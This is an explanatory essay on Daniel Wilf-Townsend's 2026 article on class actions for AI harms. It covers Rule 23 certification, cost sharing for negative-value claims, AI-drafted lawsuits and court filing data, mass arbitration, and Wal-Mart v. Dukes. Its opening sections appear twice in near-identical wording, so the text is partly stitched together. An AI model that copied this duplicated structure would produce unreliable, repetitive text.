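# Daniel Wilf-Townsend's "Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation"

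## What does the article argue, and why does it want class actions for AI harms?

"Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation" is a 2026 law review article by Daniel Wilf-Townsend, an associate professor at Georgetown University Law Center. It is about how American courts can enforce the law against companies whose AI systems harm many people at once. Aggregate litigation is any procedure that resolves many people's legal claims together. Its main US form is the class action, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in a defined group.

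Wilf-Townsend argues that two features that make AI commercially useful have opposite effects on class actions. A single system can deal with millions of people, so when it harms them, many of them have similar claims that a court could sensibly hear together. But the system can also treat each person differently, and the more their treatment varies, the harder it is to decide their claims together. Legislatures can make class actions easier or harder by how they define liability, meaning whom a victim may sue and what the victim has to prove. He therefore wants them to consider procedure while they are writing AI laws.

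Wilf-Townsend writes about suits against the makers and users of AI, such as those brought by job applicants over screening software, tenants over rent-setting algorithms, or authors over training data. In a footnote, he distinguishes this subject from how lawyers, courts and arbitrators will use AI in their own work, which a separate literature covers. Salib (2022), for instance, proposed in *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions* that machine learning algorithms resolve the individual questions that stop many class actions. Wilf-Townsend touches on that literature only in one passage on algorithms as evidence. He also doesn't predict that AI will make lawsuits cheap and numerous, as others do, including Arbel (2025) in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*. He limits the article to harms that AI already causes or soon could, and leaves out catastrophic risk.

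Wilf-Townsend posted a draft dated 1 March 2025 on SSRN, an online repository for legal and social science papers. The *Washington University Law Review* published the final version online on 25 February 2026 (volume 103, pages 777 to 828). The emphasis changed a little between versions. He began the draft's abstract, preserved in beSpacific's *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation*, by calling it "already clear" that class actions will have a distinctive role, while the published abstract begins with the conflict between scale and personalization.

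The article has drawn little visible response. Reposts of the abstract are easy to find, but a published review, reply or citation is not.

Wilf-Townsend came to AI from consumer protection and civil procedure, which Georgetown Law lists as his main subjects. Before teaching, he represented consumers, workers and government entities in class actions and constitutional cases at the firm Gupta Wessler. One of them was *Spokeo v. Robins*, a leading case on when a person whose statutory rights a company has violated can sue in federal court. His experience of class actions from the plaintiffs' side shows in his concerns, which are mostly about valid claims that nobody brings.

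### How class actions and private enforcement work

A federal lawsuit becomes a class action only when a judge certifies it under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Cindy L. Chang lists the requirements in a student note for New York University's *Journal of Intellectual Property and Entertainment Law*. The class must be too large for everyone to join the suit by name. Its members must share at least one question of law or fact, which is called commonality. The named plaintiffs must have claims typical of the class and must represent it adequately.

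A class seeking damages usually has to pass two further tests. Shared questions must outweigh individual ones, which is called predominance, and a class action must be a better way to handle the dispute than the alternatives. The judge decides early in the case whether to certify the class and can change that decision at any time before final judgment. Members of a damages class receive notice and can opt out, and the outcome binds those who stay in. The two sides fight hard over certification because it can turn one plaintiff's $500 claim against a company into a hundred thousand such claims.

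A legislature that prohibits something must also decide who can enforce the prohibition, a more basic choice than whether to allow class actions. It can leave enforcement to a government agency or let the people harmed sue, which is called private enforcement. Colorado's AI statute, as enacted in 2024, let only the state's attorney general enforce it. Wilf-Townsend counts the choice of enforcer among the most contested points in state AI bills. He cites press reports that lobbyists for Workday, a company that job applicants have sued over its screening software, got many of these bills to include model text that gives no private right to sue.

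Wilf-Townsend's case for class actions applies only where the law permits private suits. He thinks such suits do things that agencies cannot, though he does not argue that they should replace agencies. Private parties can sue when officials lack the money or the will, and the prospect of a suit deters companies that no official is watching. Lord Briggs (2026), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, made a similar point in an April speech, calling procedures for combining small claims "a vital spur to lawful behaviour" by the powerful.

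### Many defendants and many victims

Wilf-Townsend's first reason why AI in particular needs private, group enforcement is the number of potential defendants. Agencies have limited staff and tend to pursue a few large or obvious violations, but victims are close to the wrongdoing because it happened to them. This advantage of private suits grows as a kind of misconduct spreads across the economy.

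Wilf-Townsend describes machine learning as a general-purpose technology that banks, hospitals, retailers and law firms have all adopted. Some build their own tools, some license them, and many adapt a large model trained by one of a handful of companies. In his example, Meta releases a model for anyone to use, a healthcare company adapts it, a hospital licenses the result, and a clinician uses it on a patient, with bad consequences. The law could hold any of the four liable. An enforcer would have one company to watch if Meta were liable, but thousands of people if clinicians were.

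Wilf-Townsend uses two comparisons to show who might be liable for AI harms. When a steel beam fails, liability usually falls on its manufacturer or the builder, and hardly ever on the building's office tenants. When somebody writes a fraudulent advertisement on a word processor, the writer is liable, not the software company. He thinks liability for AI harms will fall on different parties in different industries, but that in many industries enforcers will have to pursue a lot of scattered actors.

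Wilf-Townsend's later advice weakens this argument for class actions. He says that holding developers liable makes class actions easier, because a developer's conduct is the same for everyone it affects. But shifting liability to developers also reduces the number of defendants, and with it the need for thousands of private enforcers. He acknowledges that the degree of dispersion depends on the liability rule, but doesn't draw out this consequence. A legislature that took his advice on developers would have to rest its case for class actions mainly on the number of victims and the cost of proof.

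Court records fit Wilf-Townsend's account of who enforces AI law. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu, Hutson and two colleagues (2026) reviewed 559 federal court opinions in which AI mattered to the dispute. When they counted the parties, they left out opinions about the use of AI in litigation itself. In the rest, the plaintiffs were individuals in 150 opinions, corporations in 138, investors in 23 and government bodies in 21. The last figure probably understates what governments do, since agencies settle many matters or resolve them by administrative order, without a court opinion. Even so, private parties bring most of the disputes in which federal judges explain how existing law applies to AI.

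I am less sure of the claim that victims know best.

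## What does the article argue, and why does it want class actions for AI harms?

"Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation" is a 2026 law review article by Daniel Wilf-Townsend, an associate professor at Georgetown University Law Center. It is about how American courts can enforce the law against companies whose AI systems harm many people at once. Aggregate litigation is any procedure that resolves many people's legal claims together. The main US form is the class action, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in a defined group.

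Wilf-Townsend argues that two features that make AI commercially useful have opposite effects on class actions. A single system can deal with millions of people, so when it harms them, it produces many similar claims that a court could sensibly hear together. But the system can also treat each person differently, and the more their treatment varies, the harder it becomes to decide their claims as one. Legislatures can make claims easier or harder to combine through their liability rules, which set whom a victim may sue and what the victim has to prove. He therefore wants legislatures to consider procedure while they are writing AI laws.

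Wilf-Townsend has in mind suits against the makers and users of AI, such as those by job applicants over screening software, tenants over rent-setting algorithms, or authors over training data. He clarifies in a footnote that his subject is not how lawyers, courts and arbitrators will use AI in their own work, which a separate literature covers. Salib (2022), in *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions*, for instance, proposed that machine learning algorithms resolve the individual questions that stop many class actions. Wilf-Townsend engages with that literature only in one passage on algorithms as evidence. He also doesn't predict that AI will make lawsuits cheap and numerous, as others do, including Arbel (2025) in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*. He sets aside catastrophic risk and considers only harms that AI already causes or soon could.

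Wilf-Townsend posted a draft dated 1 March 2025 on SSRN, an online repository for legal and social science papers. The *Washington University Law Review* published the final version online on 25 February 2026 (volume 103, pages 777 to 828). The emphasis shifted a little between the two versions. The draft's abstract, preserved in a repost on the blog beSpacific, opens by saying it is "already clear" that class actions will have a distinctive role, while the published abstract opens with the conflict between scale and personalization.

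The article has drawn little visible response. Reposts of the abstract are easy to find, but a published review, reply or citation is not.

Wilf-Townsend came to AI from consumer protection and civil procedure, which Georgetown Law lists as his fields. Before teaching, he litigated at Gupta Wessler, representing consumers, workers and government entities in class actions and constitutional cases. These included *Spokeo v. Robins*, a leading case on when people can sue in federal court over a company's violation of their statutory rights. His experience on the plaintiffs' side of class actions shows in his concerns, which are mostly about valid claims that nobody brings.

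### How class actions and private enforcement work

A federal lawsuit becomes a class action only when a judge certifies it under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Cindy L. Chang sets out the tests in a student note for New York University's *Journal of Intellectual Property and Entertainment Law*. The group must be too large for everyone to join the suit by name. Its members must share at least one question of law or fact, a requirement called commonality. The named plaintiffs must have claims typical of the group and must represent it adequately.

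A class seeking damages usually has to pass two further tests. Shared questions must outweigh individual ones, which is called predominance, and a class action must be a better way to handle the dispute than the alternatives. The judge decides whether to certify the class early in the case and can change that decision at any time before final judgment. Members of a damages class receive notice and can opt out, and the outcome binds those who stay in. The two sides fight hard over certification because a company that faced one plaintiff with a $500 claim can then face a hundred thousand of them.

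Class actions depend on a more basic choice that legislatures make about who can enforce a law. A legislature can leave enforcement to a government agency, or it can let the people harmed sue, which is called private enforcement. Colorado's AI statute, as enacted in 2024, let only the state's attorney general enforce it. Wilf-Townsend counts the choice between the two among the most contested points in state AI bills. He cites a press report that lobbyists for Workday, a company that a job applicant has sued over its screening software, got many of these bills to include model text with no private right to sue.

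Wilf-Townsend's case for class actions applies only where the law permits private suits, and he does not argue that such suits should replace agencies. He thinks they can work where agencies cannot, because private parties can sue when officials lack the money or the will, and the prospect of a suit deters companies that no official is watching. Lord Briggs (2026), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, made a similar point in an April speech, calling procedures for combining small claims "a vital spur to lawful behaviour" by the powerful.

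### Many defendants and many victims

Wilf-Townsend's first reason that AI in particular needs private, group enforcement is the number of potential defendants. Agencies have limited staff and tend to pursue a few large or obvious violations, whereas victims experience the wrongdoing directly. This advantage of private suits grows as a kind of misconduct spreads more widely across the economy.

Wilf-Townsend describes machine learning as a general-purpose technology that banks, hospitals, retailers and law firms have all adopted. Some build their own tools, some license them, and many adapt a large model trained by one of a handful of companies. In his example, Meta releases a model for anyone to use, a healthcare company adapts it, a hospital licenses the result, and a clinician uses it on a patient, with bad consequences. The law could hold any of the four liable. An enforcer would have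 only one company to watch if the law held Meta liable, but thousands of people to watch if it held clinicians liable.

Wilf-Townsend uses two comparisons to show who might be liable for AI harms. When a steel beam fails, liability usually falls on its manufacturer or the builder, and rarely on the building's office tenants. When someone writes a fraudulent advertisement on a word processor, liability falls on the writer, not the software company. He thinks liability for AI may fall on different parties in different industries, but that in many industries enforcers will have to reach many scattered actors.

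This is in tension with his later advice on developers. He says that holding them liable makes class actions easier, because a developer's conduct is much the same for everyone it affects. But the more liability shifts to developers, the fewer defendants there are, and the less need there is for dispersed private enforcers. He acknowledges that dispersion depends on the liability rule but doesn't draw out the consequence. A legislature that followed his advice would have to base its case for class actions mainly on the number of victims and the cost of proof.

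Court records fit Wilf-Townsend's picture of who enforces the law on AI. For *Visible to the Court* (2026), Yu, Hutson and two colleagues at the University of Washington reviewed 559 federal court opinions in which AI mattered to the dispute. Leaving out opinions about the use of AI in litigation itself, they counted individuals as plaintiffs in 150 opinions, corporations in 138, investors in 23 and government bodies in 21. The gap between individuals and governments is wide, though the government count probably understates what agencies do, since they resolve many matters by settlement or administrative order without a court opinion. The corporate suits are largely about patents and copyrights, not the enforcement of public rules.

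The claim that victims know best is weaker. It works for deceptive advertising, where the customer knows what the company promised, but badly for hiring software. A rejected applicant who gets a form email may not know that software did the screening, let alone how it treated other applicants. An agency that can demand records may well know more.

Wilf-Townsend's argument about the number of victims is stronger. A badly designed diagnostic tool harms patients in every hospital that uses it, often in the same way, while a physician who keeps misreading a symptom harms only their own patients. A company offering automated scans at $1 each can also serve far more patients than one that pays physicians to read them. If the tool turns out to be unlawful, a single proceeding saves the court from hearing the same evidence repeatedly and lets the defendant settle the whole matter at once. He calls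 it a homogenizing effect when one system replaces many decision-makers, and a differentiating effect when personalized treatment replaces uniform treatment. Only the homogenizing effect helps a class.

### Claims that cost more than they pay

Many AI claims will be small because consumer losses are small. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant alleged that an AI-scored video interview amounted to an illegal lie detector test, and the potential damages under Massachusetts law were $500 per person. Lawyers call such a claim a negative-value claim because it costs more to pursue than the plaintiff can expect to recover. *Representative Litigation Settlement Agreements in Artificial Intelligence Copyright Infringement Disputes* (2026) recounts that copyright holders suing AI companies have called the same problem "rational apathy." Chang considers solving this problem the core of the class action,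 which lets people obtain together what none of them would have pursued alone.

What Wilf-Townsend adds is that AI can turn large claims into negative-value claims as well. Depending on how the law defines the wrong, a plaintiff may have to show what an algorithm did and why. That can take expert witnesses, software testing and long fights over documents, some of them with an outside vendor that is not even a party to the suit. His figures are simple. A valid, provable claim for $100,000 is worth bringing if it costs $30,000 to litigate and not worth bringing if it costs $200,000. (His footnote defining "negative value" states the comparison backwards, with the cost below the gain, but the text has it right.)

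A plaintiff with a chance *p* of winning an award *V* has a financial reason to sue alone only if *pV* exceeds the cost *C*. For Wilf-Townsend's provable claim, *p* is one. If *n* people sue together, they split the common costs *F*, and each claim adds its own cost *c*, so the condition becomes *pV* > *c* + *F*/*n*.

Wilf-Townsend gives no figures for cost sharing. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 claimants split $200,000 in expert costs, each pays $200. The $100,000 claim that would have lost $100,000 on its own now leaves $99,800 after its share of those costs, before lawyers' fees. Claims of $500 cover the expert costs if more than 400 people share them, or more than 800 if the chance of winning is 50%.

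All of these savings come from *F*, not *c*. A hiring model needs to be tested for bias only once, however many people applied, but working out which of 1,000 applicants a fair model would have hired may take 1,000 separate inquiries. The savings therefore depend on the claims being similar, which Rule 23 also requires. Where personalized treatment prevents certification, it would have eliminated much of the savings anyway.

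Wilf-Townsend has no data on how high the costs are in practice, and his dollar amounts are hypothetical. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) provide independent support for the difficulty, but not for the costs, in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*. They studied disputes over access to algorithms and listed seven things that AI companies have and their opponents usually lack: the model, the data, internal documentation, usage logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. The company also demands that plaintiffs justify access to the system, but plaintiffs often need that access to produce the justification.

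Rich plaintiffs also struggle to gather evidence. In the *New York Times* suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines to search its training data. The *Times* said it had spent more than 150 hours gathering evidence when the search results on one machine were deleted, and each side blamed the other.

Pooling money solves only part of this problem. Cen and colleagues also looked at 24 proceedings in which parties fought over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence, and found that courts declined to order disclosure in 21. The leading examples are criminal cases, where the rules and stakes differ, but a class faces the same limit, because hiring better experts doesn't guarantee that a court will order disclosure. Cen and colleagues also observe that one kind of access can substitute for another, which partly rescues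 the argument. Given enough computing power, a party that never sees the inside of a model may learn nearly as much by querying it at length and studying the logs, and a class can share the cost of that work.

Some evidence suggests that class actions already serve this purpose. Yu and Hutson counted 37 class actions among the 150 opinions with individual plaintiffs, most of them based at least partly on consumer protection law. They conclude that class actions bring out AI harms in claims that would otherwise fail on procedural or economic grounds. That is plausible, but the opinions cannot show what would have happened if people had brought the same claims individually. The other 113 opinions do show that people sometimes sue over AI without a class.

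### The limits he concedes, and the problem of slow courts

Wilf-Townsend grants that class actions won't address some harms and can create bad incentives. A familiar complaint is that lawyers settle for a good fee and little for the class. Administrative agencies might resolve some mass disputes more fairly or at lower cost. And a lawsuit, whether individual or class, comes after the harm. He wants other kinds of regulation alongside litigation.

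He also lists two decades of legal changes that have made class actions harder to bring. The most damaging for AI cases may be that courts now enforce arbitration clauses with class-action waivers. A chatbot customer who accepted such terms may never get to seek class certification under Rule 23, unlike an author whose book was in a training set and who signed no agreement. This makes the case for class actions much weaker for users' claims against consumer AI companies, and the cost-sharing argument doesn't solve that problem.

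Less than three months after the article appeared, Wilf-Townsend (2026) raised a different doubt in *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, an essay for the website Lawfare dated 15 May. He told policymakers that courts are too slow to settle the basic rules for AI. He pointed to 105 copyright suits against AI companies, in which most of the big questions were still open. The *New York Times* case, filed in 2023, had more than 1,300 docket entries and was not close to a resolution in the trial court.

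Wilf-Townsend objects that slow litigation not only makes people wait but also lets companies build on the practice being challenged. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue roughly doubled to nearly $20 billion, while the *Times* case moved from a dispute over output logs to one over an expert's deposition. By the time a judge is ready to rule, a decision against the industry would upset enormous investments, and few judges want to do that when the law allows either answer. Delay can also work against AI, as when hospitals hold off on useful tools because nobody can tell them who is liable. Wilf-Townsend objects to delay even in copyright, where it favors the side he prefers, since he hopes courts will find training on copyrighted text to be fair use.

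The remedies he suggests are agency rulemaking and enforcement, clear lines for liability or safe harbors, competent outside auditors, and procedural rules that speed up cases. He calls these "alternatives, or at least complements" to private litigation.

The article's position is mostly compatible with the essay's, because the article is about enforcing rules and the essay is about making them. Clear statutes would serve both arguments. If a statute clearly defines what a company may not do, victims can collect through a class action without first spending five years litigating what the law means.

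But the article and the essay conflict on one point. In the article, Wilf-Townsend credits private enforcement with developing the law, especially where new technology raises new questions. In the essay, he warns that relying on private suits for baseline rules may mean going without clarity for years. Solow-Niederman (2024), in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, had already argued that private suits are regulating AI by deciding who can seek redress and which harms count. The essay's evidence suggests that this regulation comes late, and the article's claim about legal development looks weak wherever an industry has grown up around the disputed practice.

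Class actions may make that problem worse. Certification adds a contested stage to the case. It also multiplies the defendant's potential losses, which by the essay's own reasoning should make judges more cautious. Ritti (2026), in *Effectiveness of US class copyright claims against AI called into question*, reported experts' doubts that Rule 23 suits can give creative workers stability while AI changes faster than courts rule. The one large copyright payout Wilf-Townsend could point to in May, the $1.5 billion class settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, rested on a narrow theory of piracy and did not address training itself. A settlement like that compensates the class without establishing what the law requires of other companies.

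## Would cheap AI legal work make class actions unnecessary?

Wilf-Townsend's cost argument assumes that suing alone will stay expensive. It may not, because a chatbot can now explain a person's rights and draft a complaint in minutes. If suing cost almost nothing, people with $500 claims could sue individually and would have less need for a class action. The forecasts of cheaper and more numerous suits come from other scholars, though Wilf-Townsend has a forthcoming chapter with Kevin Tobia on generative AI and US courts.

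### Why AI might bring more lawsuits

Arbel, who teaches law at the University of Alabama, expects an "AI litigation boom" because so many disputes never reach a court. He cites an estimate that Americans leave about 120 million legal problems unresolved each year. Lawyers charge $292 an hour on average, and a common dispute costs between $2,754 and $6,370. In one early test, OpenAI's GPT-4 spotted issues in contracts about as accurately as junior lawyers did, for 25 cents instead of $74.26. Models have since improved a great deal.

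Arbel thinks AI also matters before anyone drafts a document. Sociologists divide the making of a claim into naming, blaming and claiming, which mean recognizing a harm, holding someone responsible for it, and asserting a right against that person. Most potential disputes end at one of these steps. Arbel tried telling ChatGPT that a landlord wanted him to pay for fixing mold in the basement. The reply was generic, but it explained that this is usually the landlord's responsibility, which covers all three steps. A chatbot is less help to people who don't know that anything happened to them, such as job applicants unaware that software screened them.

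Thompson (2024) uses an economic model to reach a similar forecast in *AI and the law*. He expects AI to make lawyers more productive at writing contracts and litigating. Better contracts prevent disputes, but cheaper litigation encourages them, so the net effect on the number of contract cases is uncertain. He expects tort suits to increase, because accident victims usually have no contract with whoever injured them, so better contracts wouldn't offset the effect of cheaper litigation. He doesn't predict whether meritless suits will become more common, because AI makes them cheaper both to file and to defend against.

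Thompson also expects fewer cases to settle. A plaintiff who thinks they have a chance *p* of winning *V*, and expects to spend *C* on a trial, won't accept less than *pV* − *C*. A defendant who thinks the plaintiff's chance is *q*, and expects to spend *D*, won't pay more than *qV* + *D*. They can settle only if the plaintiff's minimum is no higher than the defendant's maximum.

In a hypothetical $10,000 dispute, the plaintiff thinks the chance of winning is 70%, the defendant thinks the plaintiff's chance is 50%, and a trial would cost each of them $3,000. Both would prefer any settlement between $4,000 and $8,000 to a trial. If AI cuts the cost to $500 each, settling no longer saves them enough to make up for their disagreement about the odds. The plaintiff wants at least $6,500 and the defendant will pay no more than $5,500, so they go to trial.

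Very small claims are different because suing can cost more than the plaintiff expects to win. A plaintiff with an 80% chance of winning $500 who would have to spend $2,000 expects to lose $1,600 by suing, and a company that knows this can ignore the demand. Cheaper litigation makes the threat to sue credible, which gives the company a reason to offer a settlement. On Thompson's own formula, AI could therefore lead to fewer settlements of large claims and more settlements of small ones, which would help consumers who can't rely on a class action.

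Arbel doubts that courts would simply absorb the extra work. He compares procedural rules to thermostats that judges and legislatures adjust when too many cases arrive, for instance by raising fees or demanding more evidence. Two Supreme Court decisions, in 2007 and 2009, required complaints to state facts that make the claim plausible. Research that Arbel cites found the change had little effect on filing except among plaintiffs without lawyers. In large toxic injury cases, some judges issue "Lone Pine" orders, which require every plaintiff to produce early evidence of injury and its cause or face dismissal. If judges responded to a flood of AI-drafted complaints by requiring similar evidence, the expense of producing it would make suing alone more expensive again.

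### Drafting costs and proof costs

Thompson's model treats the cost of going to trial as a single amount, but AI may affect some parts of that cost very differently from others. If *d* is the cost of drafting and filing and *e* is the cost of proof, the condition for suing alone becomes *pV* > *d* + *e*.

A hypothetical $500 claim with an 80% chance of success is worth $400 on average. If drafting and filing it cost $2,000, nobody would bring it. If AI cut that cost to $50 and proof cost another $100, the total would be $150 and the claim would be worth bringing. But if proof cost $50,000, the claim wouldn't be worth bringing even if drafting and filing were free.

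A total of $50 for drafting and filing is realistic only in a small claims court, where the fee can be under $100. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) gives the federal filing fee as $405, more than the expected value of the claim.

Some AI claims are cheap to prove. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger complained to a Canadian small claims tribunal that the airline's chatbot had wrongly told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. He had a screenshot of the conversation, and the tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages. He didn't need a class action, and a good chatbot to draft the complaint would make one even less necessary. An applicant who suspects hiring software of discriminating lacks that kind of evidence, because the employer or its vendor holds the records.

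AI could reduce the cost of proof too. In *Judging AI*, a federal judge tested generative AI on a document-heavy case and used it to find exhibits and summarize testimony that keyword searches tended to miss or bury. Plaintiffs' lawyers face the same task on a larger scale when a company hands over its files. AI could also help an expert design and run a statistical test for bias. These savings might make many mid-sized claims worth bringing individually.

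But they mostly come after the plaintiff has obtained the evidence. The disputes over access to algorithms that Cen and colleagues studied were about whether a party could see the system at all, and reading faster doesn't settle that. A court order protecting trade secrets may forbid the plaintiff from uploading the material to an outside chatbot. At trial, someone qualified usually has to defend the analysis under questioning. AI helps most where an outsider can test the product directly, as with a public chatbot, and least where only the defendant can run the system on real cases.

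Another possibility is that one plaintiff pays to prove the case and others reuse the result. Since *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), federal judges have been able to let new plaintiffs rely on findings made against the defendant in an earlier case. But the first plaintiff then has to spend $50,000 on a $500 claim for the benefit of strangers. The defendant can also settle with that plaintiff before the court makes any finding. A class action avoids the problem by spreading the cost across all class members from the start.

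### What court records show

Self-represented litigants, who sue or defend without a lawyer, are most likely to benefit from cheap drafting. Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from 2005 onward, excluding prisoners' cases and organized mass litigation. The share with a self-represented party stayed around 11% until 2022 and reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Suits by self-represented plaintiffs roughly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides barely changed, so the growth doesn't seem to come from clients dropping their lawyers.

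Shah and Levy split 86 case categories by how often people had represented themselves before AI. The self-represented share rose sharply in categories where this was already common, such as civil rights and foreclosure, but barely moved in the others, which include patents, product liability and insurance. Their explanation is that a chatbot can write a good factual account for a self-represented plaintiff but can't carry out months of discovery and expert testimony.

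This is the best available evidence, though indirect, that AI has cut the cost of drafting more than the cost of proof. The categories are broad. Employment discrimination counts as "simple", for example, although a claim that an algorithm discriminated could be very hard to prove. The filing data also stop in 2025, and AI systems have become much more capable since.

Docket entries per case also grew. In the 54 federal districts with full docket data, entries in the first 180 days of self-represented cases rose from 16.9 per case before AI to 23.3 in the second quarter of 2025. Because there were also more of these cases, their total entries per court rose 158%. In cases with lawyers, entries also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5 per case. Cheap drafting therefore doesn't necessarily make a dispute cheaper to finish, because each side can produce more papers for the other to answer.

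Shah and Levy checked for AI use directly by running a commercial detector, Pangram, on 1,600 complaints, 200 for each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The sample included complaints written by lawyers, so the 18% is not the rate among self-represented people.

Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise in filings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* attributes the rise to household debt and weaker federal enforcement. The debt explanation doesn't fit well, because people who fall behind on debts are usually sued rather than suing, and the number of cases in which only the defendant was self-represented fell. Weaker enforcement is more plausible for 2025, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped or rolled back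 dozens of actions, but the self-represented share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year. To the extent that weaker enforcement did cause the rise, it supports Wilf-Townsend's view that private suits matter most when agencies withdraw.

Self-represented litigants are filing more cases but not winning a larger share of them. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found about the same mix of outcomes as before: 63% dismissed by a judge, 23% settled, and under 1% clearly won. In the $500 example with cheap proof, the claim is worth bringing only if the chance of success is above 30%. The example assumes an 80% chance, which may be too high for someone without a lawyer, even though small claims courts are easier to navigate than federal ones.

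Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for self-represented complaints that seemed AI-written in civil rights and other statutory cases. He scored each complaint for even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words typical of AI prose. Among finished cases filed after ChatGPT's release without a court's standard form, judges dismissed 61.1% of those with high scores and 53.6% of the rest. The high-scoring complaints cited more law, but their cases were more likely to end before the defendant had answered. Their win rate was 6.4%, compared with 8.4% for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

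These figures don't show that AI hurts people's cases. People whose weak claims lawyers have turned away may rely on it most, and many recent cases are still pending. Cohen-Sasson distinguishes "access to drafting" from effective access, meaning the ability to survive early review and get a remedy. Nearly 80% of the high-scoring complaints came from people who had not appeared before in his sample, so AI does seem to bring new people into court, though without visibly improving their chances there.

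State courts handle over 90% of civil cases, including most small ones, and the first systematic data on AI use in those courts came out in November 2026. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, a summary by the researchers, the share of Santa Clara County complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that the share also exceeded a third in San Francisco, and that both counties' figures exclude debt collection cases. Among Santa Clara's self-represented litigants, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026).

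The Stanford researchers warn that such estimates depend heavily on method. One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints, depending on its settings. They calibrated their own estimate using nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found fake citations, and measured how many new complaints resembled those filings more than they resembled filings from before ChatGPT. They consider the result conservative.

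Nobody has yet shown that consumers are using AI to win the $500 claims that class actions exist to combine. The published Stanford figures don't separate out small consumer claims or show who won. The federal studies provide little evidence about such claims, because a suit based only on state law usually needs more than $75,000 in dispute to get into federal court. Even a perfect detector of AI use could not show whether a person would have sued without it.

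### Companies that already sue in bulk

Companies were filing small suits in bulk long before generative AI. Wilf-Townsend's 2022 *Harvard Law Review* article, *Assembly-Line Plaintiffs*, describes companies that bring huge numbers of debt collection cases against consumers. It attributes their continuing growth to rising consumer debt and "improvements in their litigation technology," in a passage that Arbel quotes.

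Debt collection suits are profitable one at a time because they cost little to prove. The creditor already has the account records and can reuse the same complaint with a new name and amount. Many defendants never respond, as Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* notes, so the creditor wins by default. By contrast, a consumer suing over an algorithm faces a defendant that has the records and lawyers who will respond.

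AI could therefore help creditors more than consumers. Arbel reports that debt buyers rarely sue for less than $500, and often not for less than $1,000, because it isn't worth the trouble. Cheaper filing would lower that threshold. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that state civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes. Court researchers don't know whether AI was responsible. Since contract disputes include debt collection, the extra plaintiffs may well have been companies.

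AI might still help consumers who are sued, by explaining a summons and drafting an answer, but that wouldn't replace class actions, which are for people with claims of their own. Consumers would also have to act, and Arbel cites research finding that poor households are twice as likely as middle-income ones to do nothing about a legal problem. A class action for damages includes such people unless they opt out.

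### Mass arbitration

Individual claims matter most where people have no other option, as when a contract requires arbitration and waives class actions. Plaintiffs' lawyers have responded with mass arbitration, in which a firm signs up thousands of customers or workers and files a separate demand for each. Companies often promise in these contracts to pay most of the arbitration fees, which made sense when few people filed.

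In 2019, one law firm filed thousands of arbitration demands against the food delivery company DoorDash for couriers who said they were employees, not contractors. DoorDash's share of the fees was $1,900 per case, or nearly $12 million in total. It refused to pay and tried to resolve the claims through a class settlement instead. In February 2020, a federal judge ordered it to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers individually, as its contract required.

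Supporters of mass arbitration say it holds companies to terms they wrote and lets people bring claims that the waivers were meant to prevent. It can also lead companies to allow class actions again. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021, after lawyers had filed about 75,000 demands on behalf of users of its Echo speakers.

Companies object that the fees force them to settle regardless of the claims' merit. Thompson's formula supports this objection. A company that thinks it has an 80% chance of losing a $500 claim would pay up to $400 to avoid the award and another $1,900 to avoid the fee. It would pay up to $1,900 even if the claim were worthless. Business groups add that some firms sign up clients without checking that they ever used the product. AI could aggravate this problem by making it cheaper to recruit clients and draft demands, but it could also make the checking cheaper.

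Although claims in mass arbitration are filed individually, they rely on the same cost sharing as a class action, because one firm investigates the company once and spreads the expense over thousands of clients. Some companies have tried to group the decisions as well. Ticketmaster adopted rules under which rulings in a few test cases would govern the remaining cases, even for claimants who had no say in the test cases. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a federal appeals court refused to enforce those rules, partly because they bound people without the protections that a class action gives its members.

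## When can many claims over one AI system be decided together?

A class can share the cost of proof only if a judge finds its members' claims similar enough to decide together. Wilf-Townsend says this depends partly on how the company uses AI and partly on what the law requires a victim to prove. The homogenizing effect makes people's experiences more alike, and the differentiating effect makes them less alike. He adds a proof effect, which makes it easier or harder for a court to find out what happened to each person.

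### One algorithm in place of many managers

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women tried to sue Wal-Mart together for sex discrimination in pay and promotion. The Supreme Court refused to let them sue as a class. Wal-Mart left those decisions to local managers, so proof that one manager had discriminated would prove nothing about another, and the majority saw no "glue" holding the reasons for so many decisions together.

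Wilf-Townsend asks what would have happened if Wal-Mart had made such decisions with a single algorithm. One test for bias would have covered everyone the algorithm scored, and evidence of what the company knew when it adopted the tool would also have been common to the class. Individual questions would have remained, such as how much pay each woman lost, but judges deal with such questions in most class actions. The *Dukes* majority itself accepted that an employer using one biased test on all applicants could face a class of everyone the test might have hurt.

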